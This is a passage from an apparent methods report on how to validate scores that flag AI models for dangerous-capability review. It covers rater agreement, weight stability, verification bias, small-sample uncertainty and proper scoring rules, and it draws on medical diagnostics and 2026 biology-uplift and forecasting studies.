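| Discrimination: do positive cases score higher than negative ones? | Full evaluations of high and low scorers | Roughly, with wide margins |
| Calibration: do models given a 15% chance prove positive 15% of the time? | Stated probabilities, and dozens of outcomes at each level | Only well enough to expose gross errors |
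| Usefulness: do decisions based on the score cost less than decisions without it? | The same outcomes, plus the cost of each kind of error | Roughly, if people agree on the costs |

Tests of agreement and stability can show that a score is bad, but not that it is good. For example, a score that counted the letters in a model's name would pass both tests perfectly without measuring any dangerous capability.

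### Agreement between scorers

Raw agreement is misleading when positives are rare. Suppose two assessors each flag 10 of 100 models, and only five models are on both lists (an invented example). They agree on 90 models, but two assessors who each flagged 10 models at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible gain over chance. Here that gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

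Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on their Systemic Risk Index in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. The index grades 18 AI models on how safely they respond to 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. Where a benchmark had no fixed answer key, two language models graded the responses, with a kappa of 0.83 between them over 12,039 responses. Kappa was 0.82 between two human raters, and 0.78 and 0.79 between the language models and the humans.

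The human comparisons cover fewer than 100 responses, though. One grader had a perfect kappa with the humans on loss of control, but that was based on five responses. On harmful manipulation, with 50 responses, its kappa was only 0.66.

Raters find it harder to agree when the thing they are rating is vague. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who said benchmarks are less useful in practice than intended partly because raters struggle to agree on safety concepts. This is a reason to calculate kappa separately for each predictor in a score. Two assessors will rarely disagree about whether training took more than 10^26 operations if the developer has published the figure, but they may well disagree about whether a model can work unaided for a day. If they do, the builder should define that predictor more tightly or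 drop it.

### Changing the weights at random

Emmerson and colleagues let readers change how the index combines its evidence. One setting scores each item by its worst result across several rewordings and scenarios instead of its average. This lowers the models' scores, which run from 0 to 100 with higher meaning safer, by 14 to 37 points, but no model moves more than two places in the ranking. The setting would therefore make little difference to a regulator deciding which models to examine first. It would matter more if the regulator required a score of 60, since 16 of the 18 models would pass on averages and only seven on worst cases.

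Another control sets how much a model's general capability counts against it:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is capability on a scale of 0 to 100, and w is a weight the reader chooses. In an invented example, a strong model has a safety score of 85 and a capability of 70, and a weak model has 60 and 20. The strong model ranks higher when w is 0, but the weak one ranks higher once w passes 0.26. The index does not determine the right value of w, and Emmerson and colleagues do not compare any setting with outcomes.

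A builder can test stability more thoroughly by drawing thousands of random sets of weights, recalculating every score with each set, and counting how often each model is above the cut-off. In an invented example, three predictors are on a common scale, in standard deviations above the average:

| Model | Hacking benchmark | General index | Training compute | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
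| A | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

*Invented data.*

B is above C on every predictor, so no set of positive weights can reverse them. A is ahead of B with equal weights, but only because of the hacking benchmark. A beats B whenever that benchmark gets more than a quarter of the total weight, which happens in 56% of draws if every combination of weights is equally likely. Experts may be able to settle whether A or B ranks higher without agreeing on exact weights. If they agree that the hacking benchmark matters most, its weight is at least a third and A wins every draw. If they agree that it matters least, A wins 19% of the draws that fit that judgment.

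A model that is flagged under some weights but not others is a good candidate for specialist review. But a score can be stable just because its predictors are all versions of the same benchmark. No choice of weights will then change the ranking, even if the benchmark has nothing to do with danger.

### A test against full evaluations

No research preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to test an AI risk score against later full evaluations. The closest work either checks agreement, as Emmerson and colleagues do, or forecasts benchmark scores instead of evaluation results. Medicine has used a four-step method for this kind of test for decades, so the method is not the obstacle.

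The builder first fixes the predictors, weights and cut-off in writing, along with how to handle missing test results and which version of which capability threshold counts as the outcome. Otherwise, a builder with eight outcomes and a free choice of cut-off will nearly always find a cut-off that fits. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did the equivalent in the laboratory trial with 153 participants. They registered their main outcome in advance and their statistical plan before anyone revealed who had used AI. The people who judged success also did not know who had used AI.

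The builder then scores each model before its full evaluation begins and hides the scores from the specialists. Otherwise the specialists may search hardest in models with high scores, or the builder may use results from the evaluation to set the predictors.

The models in the test should also be newer than those used to design the score. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?* describes the usual approach in criminal justice, which is to build a tool on a random half of the cases and test it on the other half. A random split works badly for AI because closely related models, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, could end up in opposite halves, and the test would then overstate how well the score works on unfamiliar models. Holding out the newest generation makes the test harder, but it matches how people would use the score, which is on new models.

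Finally, specialists fully evaluate every flagged model and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

A test like this is realistic for cyber capabilities. A score for biological danger would have to be tested against a weaker outcome, because laboratory trials on dozens of models are not feasible.

### Verification bias

In a hypothetical example, a regulator scores 400 models and flags 40. Specialists evaluate all 40 and find 6 positives. They also evaluate 60 models drawn at random from the other 360 and find 1 positive.

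Among the models that specialists evaluated, the score flagged 6 of 7 positives, or 86%. But specialists evaluated only 60 of the 360 low scorers, so the one positive among those 60 represents about six. The full set of 400 models therefore contains about 12 positives, of which the score flagged about half.

| | Counting evaluated models only | Corrected for sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86% | 50% |
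| Specificity | 63% | 91% |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 15% |
| Base rate | 7% | 3% |

*Invented data.*

The error in the first column is called verification bias. It arises because a positive score makes it more likely that anyone checks the case, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for it in 1983. The method applies the share of positives found among the evaluated low scorers to all the low scorers, and does the same for the flagged models:

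sensitivity = (flagged × share positive) / (flagged × share positive + unflagged × share positive)

where each share comes from the evaluated models in that group. Here this is (40 × 6/40) / (40 × 6/40 + 360 × 1/60), or 6/12.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a medical example in which the correction reverses the conclusion. Doctors scan 500 patients for cancer and 100 have abnormal results. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Without correction, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%, so the scan seems to catch nearly every cancer but give many false alarms. With correction, sensitivity is 57% and specificity is 91%.

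The positive predictive value does not change in the invented example. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a medical methods paper, explains that predictive values stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked, but not if other information about the patient also affects that choice.

The correction also assumes that the evaluated low scorers are typical of all low scorers, which can be badly wrong. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analysed a prostate cancer study that gave 403 men three screening tests each. All three tests were negative for 221 of the men, and only one of these had a biopsy. He had it because a computer program had spotted a lesion on his scan. Applied literally, the correction would treat him as typical of the other 220. Day and colleagues recommend checking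 a random share of the people who test negative. Evaluators of AI models likewise need to test a random share of low scorers, not just those that an engineer happens to have doubts about.

Giving low scorers a shorter evaluation saves effort, but any dangerous capabilities it misses make the score look more accurate than it is. Radiologists call this practice differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of lung scans in which 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray of their blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. Any clots they missed this way would have made the scans look more accurate than they were. An automated test suite would be a poor substitute for a full evaluation because it could miss dangerous capabilities, particularly if the score already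 uses similar benchmarks.

A better way to save effort is to sample a larger share of the models near the cut-off. Suppose 60 of the 360 unflagged models are just below the cut-off and 300 are far below it. Specialists could evaluate 30 from each group, and each positive would then count as two models in the first group and ten in the second. If most missed positives are near the cut-off, as they will be for any reasonable score, the estimate depends less on luck than it would if specialists evaluated 60 of the 360 at random and counted each positive as six.

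### How little a few positives prove

The estimate of 50% depends on one model. If specialists had judged that model negative, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%, and if they had found one more positive, it would be 33%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study of a screening test for cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have cut it to 70%. In their simulations of 5,000 patients, of whom 10% had a biopsy, the true AUC was 0.75, but the corrected AUC usually fell between 0.58 and 0.86. That is about as precise as a study of 100 patients who all had a biopsy.

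Even if none of the 60 is positive, some low scorers could still be. If a share p of the low scorers is positive, the chance that 60 random ones are all negative is (1 − p)^60. This chance is 5% when p is 4.9%, so a sample with no positives would be unlikely only if p were higher than that. By the rule of three, after n negatives in a row, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 models. At that rate, the score would have missed 18 positives among the 360 low scorers and caught 6 of 24, a sensitivity of 25% rather than the 100% suggested by the sample.

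With one positive among the 60, the 95% interval for the share runs from almost zero to 8.9%. At the upper end, the score would miss 32 models and have a sensitivity of 16%. The upper limits of 18 and 32 missed models are slightly too high because the specialists have already examined a sixth of the group, but correcting for this only lowers them to about 16 and 30.

Larger samples reduce the uncertainty only slowly. Showing that fewer than 1% of low scorers are positive requires 299 negative results in a row, which in this example means evaluating most of the 360.

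A score's sensitivity is uncertain even when specialists have evaluated every model, because so few models have the capability. If the score flags 7 of 8 such models, the 95% interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 47% to 99.7%. If the true sensitivity were 47%, the score would flag 7 or more of the 8 only about 2.5% of the time.

| Positives caught | Observed sensitivity | 95% interval |
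|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 47% to 99.7% |
| 35 of 40 | 87.5% | 73% to 96% |
| 175 of 200 | 87.5% | 82% to 92% |

The first row shows the best result a score could have achieved on the three models OpenAI had designated Critical in cybersecurity by November 2026. The true uncertainty is even wider, because these intervals treat the models as independent.

Calibration is just as hard to measure. Suppose the builder had given each flagged model a 14% chance of being positive. The observed rate, 6 out of 40, is 15%, close to that estimate, but the interval runs from 6% to 30%. The result would rule out an estimate of 50% but would be little evidence against one of 8% or 25%. If the builder had given each unflagged model a 0.5% chance, a sample of 60 would have a 26% chance of including at least one positive, so finding one would not discredit that estimate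 either.

The test quickly shows whether the score helps choose which models to evaluate. With about 12 positives among 400 models, 40 chosen at random would include 1.2 on average, while the 40 chosen using the score included 6. A stricter test would compare the score with the best simple alternative, such as evaluating the 40 models with the most training compute. If that also finds 6, the other predictors have added nothing so far.

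### Why a good AUC can hide bad flags

Because AUC ignores the base rate, a score can have an excellent AUC even when its false flags far outnumber its true ones.

A precision-recall curve makes this visible. Precision is another name for positive predictive value and recall for sensitivity, and the curve plots one against the other at every possible cut-off. The table gives three points on the curve for a score with an AUC of 0.9, assuming that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread among positives and negatives:

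| Recall | Precision at a base rate of 2% | Precision at a base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 88% |
| 50% | 23% | 78% |
| 80% | 9% | 55% |

*Invented data.*

An AUC of 0.9 is far higher than the Public Safety Assessment has reached in any court. Yet at a base rate of 2%, if a regulator used a score with that AUC to catch 80% of the dangerous models, 10 out of 11 flags would be false. The resulting precision of 9% is still more than four times that of a useless score, whose precision equals the base rate at every cut-off. Because precision depends on the base rate, the precision-recall curves of two scores aren't comparable if the scores were tested on populations with different base rates.

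Such curves need good data on models with low scores. If specialists evaluate only flagged models, recall is wrong at every point, and the right-hand end of the curve, where the cut-off is low, is missing. With eight positives, the curve has only eight steps, so changing one verdict visibly moves it.

Neither AUC nor the curve checks whether the score's probabilities are right, since doubling every probability would leave both unchanged. Proper scoring rules do check this. They are measures on which forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they really believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

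q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating or understating the danger makes the expected score worse.

Brier scores are hard to interpret for rare events because a useful score can improve them only slightly. Suppose 2% of models are positive. A forecaster who gives every model a 2% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.0196. The score from the section on base rates, where 8 of 400 models were positive, gets 0.0177 if it correctly assigns 14% to the models it flags and 0.45% to the rest. That is an improvement of only about 10%, although the score cut the regulator's costs by 70%.

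The logarithmic rule is more sensitive to small probabilities. It penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. On the same example it shows an improvement of 27%. If a model proves positive, the penalty is 3.9 for a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance, 6.9 for one who said 0.1%, and infinite for one who said 0%. The Brier score would penalize all three almost equally. The logarithmic rule suits danger scores better because the error that matters most is near-certainty that a dangerous model is safe. Its infinite penalty also means that a builder must never let the score output exactly zero.

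### Full evaluations as a stand-in for harm

A score that passed all these tests would predict what specialists find, but their findings may not capture what matters, and the evidence from biology is discouraging. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Anyone who used either result as the outcome would have classified 2025 models as dangerous.

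Hong and colleagues gave novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to try to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Participants had no protocols and were trained only in safety and the use of AI models. Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet. By this standard, a score that had flagged the models would have been wrong.

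But the trial is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. With nine successes in total, the interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The participants were beginners, who often struggled to get correct DNA sequences out of the models. An attacker might have more skill and more than eight weeks. On the other hand, the trial supplied a laboratory, materials, and AI models without the usual safety filters, all of which an attacker would have to obtain.

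Written tests are likely to overstate how much a model helps, while laboratory trials on beginners may understate it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, describes how each further substitution of one measure for another weakens the link to harm, and notes that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

Kaur (2026) works out the limits of a negative result in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model does so for 1 in 2,000. If a model answers 520 prompts without a harmful reply, the odds that it is dangerous fall by only 23%. The rule of three applies to prompts as well as to models.

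Kaur also calculates that if skilled testers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. The rates are illustrative, but they suggest that specialists would learn more about the sampled low scorers from a few serious attempts by experts than from a long list of prompts.

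Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to test whether a safe task can stand in for a dangerous one. Researchers would measure how similar the two tasks are, and trust the safe task only if it predicts performance on other, similar tasks. The paper is inconsistent about how well it must predict. In the main text, a safe task must explain at least 25% of the variation, which means a correlation of 0.5, but the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6%. With the coefficients assumed in the worked example, even a completely dissimilar task would have a 68% chance of passing. The idea is sound, but researchers would still have to infer performance on the dangerous task from the other tasks, because nobody can ethically measure it directly.

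### Expert forecasts as a stand-in

Forecasts can cover harms that no evaluation reaches, and the trial provided a rare chance to check some. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results beforehand. They included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts. The median forecast in each group for the share of participants completing all three tasks was:

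| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the laboratory work best but made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, however, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The result is still a concern for any score fitted to a panel of specialists, because if the panel overestimates what novices can do, the score will too.

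Superforecasters did worse than domain experts on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 2022 forecasts of how well language models would do on three benchmarks. Superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20%, while domain experts gave them 21%, 25% and 44%. Under the logarithmic rule, the average penalty was 2.2 for superforecasters and 1.25 for experts.

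Forecasters thus underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks and overestimated how much it would help a novice in the lab. In a forecast of harm, these errors would push in opposite directions and might cancel out, but a forecast that is right for that reason will become wrong when one of the errors shrinks.

Of the 65 forecasters who took part again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after learning the results of the trial, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute also asked for their estimates if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the others. Despite the fivefold difference, the median rose only to 0.7%, so the forecasters saw succeeding in the laboratory as one obstacle among several. Someone building a score could use such answers to turn an evaluation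 result into a rough estimate of harm.

The forecasts also moved much closer together in the second survey. Some of this may reflect growing knowledge, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial results, and copying would bring forecasts together whether or not they were right.
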